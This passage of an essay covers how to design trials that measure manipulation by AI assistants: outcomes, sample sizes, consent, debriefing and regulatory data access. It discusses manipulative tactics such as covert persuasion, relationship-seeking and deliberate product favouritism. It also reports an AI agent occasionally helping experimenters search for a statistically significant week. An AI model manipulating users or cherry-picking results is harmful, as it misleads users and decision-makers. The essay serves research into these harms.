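The strength of the tactic matters as much as the control. In that trial, attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking AI and was lower with the most extreme version, which people seem to have found excessive. A researcher who exaggerated a tactic to make its effect easier to detect could therefore underestimate the effect. At least one group should get the tactic at the strength users encounter in the product.

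### Actions, money, wellbeing and second thoughts

Wherever possible, a study should record what people do, not just what they report. Zhao and colleagues found that participants who had taken the longer break later reported less AI use than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The records were imprecise and covered only ChatGPT, so the self-reports could still be right, but without the records the study would have seemed much more conclusive.

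Studies can measure actions other than purchases. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once. For political influence, a study could measure signatures, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes in attitudes poorly predicted which strategies got people to sign.

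Harm is easier to add up when it is measured in money, provided researchers count the loss and not the amount spent. They should compare average losses between everyone who got the tactic and everyone who got the neutral reply, including people who bought nothing. Comparing only buyers would miss the harm done by pushing people into buying something they didn't need.

Wellbeing is closer to what people care about, but it responds slowly to AI use and has many other causes. The trials by Zhao, Ibrahim, Kirk and their colleagues lasted between two and four weeks, and none found an effect of its main intervention on general emotional wellbeing. In Kirk's trial, the estimated effect of a relationship-seeking AI on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out a large average effect within a month, but not a serious effect on a few people or one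 that takes a year to develop.

Companies will often want to use measures they already collect, such as time in the app or the share of replies that get a thumbs-up. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) proposes that researchers who use such measures state the evidence linking these measures to people's welfare. In the case of manipulation, higher scores could go with lower welfare, since people may give a high rating to an assistant that has misled them.

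Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse their decision once they know what happened. After the three-week follow-up, the woman would learn that the assistant had deliberately favoured one model. She would then see a fair comparison of the two and could exchange hers for free. If she prefers the other one, the tactic probably led her to a choice she would not have made with better information.

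The share of users who accept a free swap can understate or overstate how many regret their choice. Some may keep a product they regret because they want to defend their purchase or because swapping a vacuum cleaner is a nuisance. Others may be so annoyed at the assistant that they return a product that suits them. The control group should therefore see the same comparison and get the same offer. If 12 percent of the control group and 20 percent of the people exposed to the tactic switch, the 8-point difference is a better estimate of regretted choices than 20 percent, though some of it would still reflect annoyance at the tactic. A person who keeps the product may still object to how the assistant sold it to her, which is process harm without outcome harm.

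### How many people?

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. If the true effect is as large as they assume, they then have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If there is no effect, they have a 5 percent chance of one. For a comparison of averages between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

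where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For an event that happens to a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 standard deviations, like one openly persuasive conversation | about 121 |
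| 0.034 standard deviations, like eight weeks of covert persuasion | about 13,600 |
| A rise in a harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 users | about 23,500 |

The first two effects come from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. The number of people needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the reduction in its size. The covert effect was about a tenth the size of the open one, so detecting it takes about 110 times as many people. A trial with roughly 1,050 people per group and no other information would have about a 12 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034.

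Measuring people's attitudes before the trial can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in final attitudes comes from differences that existed at the start, and adjusting for the starting answers removes it. If the correlation between people's first and last answers is *r*, the required number falls to 1 − *r*² times what it would be without the adjustment.

| Correlation between first and last answers | To detect 0.36 | To detect 0.034 |
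|---|---|---|
| No baseline measure | 121 | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 10,200 |
| 0.7 | 62 | 6,900 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,600 |

Comparing participants' initial answers with their later ones works well only if the questions match. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked participants whether they would seek advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, then asked each week about the specific one they were using. They decided these were different questions and left the first out of their main analysis.

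A baseline measure barely helps predict who will suffer a rare harm, such as losing their savings because of an assistant, since almost nobody will have suffered it in the month before the trial. Researchers could instead recruit people at higher risk. If the same tactic raised the rate of harm among them from 1 to 2 in 100, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each arm, though the result would apply only to similar people.

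A study also needs more participants when few users encounter the tactic. Suppose a tactic changes attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations among users who meet it, but only one user in ten ever raises the subject. The average effect across all users is then 0.036, and detecting it takes about 12,100 people per group. If the software randomly assigns a reply only after a user raises the subject, researchers can compare just those users. They need 121 of them per group, which means following about 1,210 people per group. The shopping study delays random assignment mainly for this reason.

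If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 23,500 people per group has to start with about 29,400. Dropout that differs between groups is a worse problem because a larger sample doesn't fix it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 26 percent of the people on the one-day break did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 percent of those on the longer break, who had a much larger bonus to collect. Paying both groups equally might have reduced the gap.

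A trial that records no serious harm only puts an upper limit on the rate of harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so a trial of 3,000 people with no cases can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Among a million users, that result is still compatible with 1,000 people coming to harm. The limit assumes that the researchers would have noticed every case, and it doesn't apply to groups they excluded.

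### Consent, losses and debriefing

Participants can't give fully informed consent to a hidden tactic, because a full description would reveal it. A reasonable compromise is to tell them at the start that the assistant may try to influence some of their choices and that the researchers will explain the tactic afterwards. Participants could then withdraw their data.

Telling participants in the consent form that the assistant may try to manipulate them also warns them. Researchers can estimate how much this warning affects the results by randomly assigning participants to a form that displays it prominently or one that lists it among several possible risks. An ethics committee would have to approve both versions.

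Researchers can leave some disclosures until the end of a study. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked participants for their Replika conversations only at the end, because people who expect someone to read their chats may write differently. Participants could refuse, so they kept control of the most private data. This wouldn't justify hiding the risk of manipulation, because participants can't withdraw from an experience they have already had.

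Participants' losses are easier to limit in purchases than in most other decisions. Researchers can choose pairs of products in which the worse one is safe and works, and refund any overpayment afterwards. If 260 people in a group each buy a product worth $20 less than they paid, full refunds cost $5,200. Participants shouldn't hear about the refund beforehand, or the choice would become partly hypothetical. An independent board should be able to review the results during the trial and stop it if people lose more than expected.

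Debriefing should involve more than a paragraph at the end of the study. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a video and written instructions, then required them to complete a comprehension quiz. Some evidence suggests that explanations can undo false beliefs. In experiments where AI promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

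Feelings and habits may be harder to correct than false beliefs. When Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the AI, 16 percent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards. A fact sheet is unlikely to help them much, so companionship trials need staff to watch for distress during the study and respond to it.

Debriefing also conflicts with the delayed follow-up. Researchers can't measure how long a tactic's effect would have lasted if they explain the tactic immediately, but the longer they wait, the longer people act on a false belief. In the shopping study, researchers can run the three-week follow-up while participants can still return the product, and debrief them immediately afterwards. For advice about medication, even a day would be too long to wait.

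Researchers often exclude vulnerable people, but including them is easier to defend when a trial removes a suspected tactic, because the new version should be safer than the one they already use. They would still need support during the study, and removing the tactic could upset people who have become attached to the assistant.

### Who runs the trial and who sees the data?

Only the company that runs an assistant can randomise its behaviour for ordinary users, and that company has an interest in the result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that, in routine product tests, some experimenters asked an AI agent questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?", and the agent occasionally complied. A company could use the same kind of search to find a week in which a manipulative tactic appeared harmless.

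Registering a study's outcomes and duration beforehand limits a company's ability to choose them after seeing the results. Registration works better if an outside team holds the analysis plan, receives the raw results directly and can publish without the company's approval. Ethical review can be partly independent even when the study is internal. For example, the committee that oversaw the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues belongs to Google DeepMind, but independent academics chair it.

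*Outer Limits* (2026) describes a way to experiment without a platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that reorders the posts in their social media feeds. A similar extension could perhaps remove sponsored recommendations from an assistant's replies, but it would not reach people who use the assistant on their phones. Users can also donate their logs, but logs alone don't give researchers a randomised comparison.

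In the European Union, outsiders may soon get more data from ChatGPT, the largest assistant. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing.

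Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will be able to request data for studying such risks. Other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is unlikely to include many private conversations. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of adverts, which could help researchers study commercial influence.

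It is unclear how far these rights extend. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, but most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Access to data also wouldn't let researchers run experiments, so the law would help most if a company had already randomised or staggered a change and researchers could request the release dates and outcomes.

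### Do ethical limits exclude the worst harms?

Even if these designs are sound, a critic could object that they leave out the most serious harms. No ethics committee would approve a trial in which an assistant encourages suicide or tries to talk people out of their savings. The permitted trials involve vacuum cleaners, refunds and healthy volunteers, so they could find only small effects and make a dangerous assistant look safe.

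The power calculation strengthens this objection. If a trial added a manipulative tactic and enrolled enough people to detect a rise in a serious harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000, it would be expected to harm about 23 extra people. No scientific benefit would justify that for a harm such as suicide.

Removal trials are the best reply, because they reduce the risk to users instead of adding to it. If an assistant already used by millions may be doubling a serious harm, the company can remove the suspected behaviour for 23,500 randomly chosen users and compare them with 23,500 who keep the current version. If the behaviour does double the harm, the expected number of victims across the two groups falls from 94 to about 70, and the control group is in no more danger than before.

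This is only defensible while the company is genuinely unsure whether the behaviour is harmful. Once it has good reason to believe it is, it should remove the behaviour for everyone. If removal takes a few days for technical reasons, the company could still randomise the order in which users lose the behaviour, but a few days of data would reveal little about a rare harm.

Researchers can also study the steps before the harm. A trial might measure only whether an assistant makes distressed people less willing to call a friend or a doctor. Researchers would then have to use medical records or case reviews to link that reluctance to serious injury. The estimate would be less certain than one from a trial that measured injury directly, but better than assuming that no harm occurs because no trial has recorded it.

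These replies work for behaviour that is already in a product, but they don't help much with a tactic that no company has released yet. Researchers can't remove a tactic from an assistant that doesn't use it, and a safe version of the experiment may leave out what makes the tactic dangerous. They can measure how often a model attempts the tactic and how people respond when little is at stake, but any estimate of severe harm would depend on assumptions that they could test only after release.
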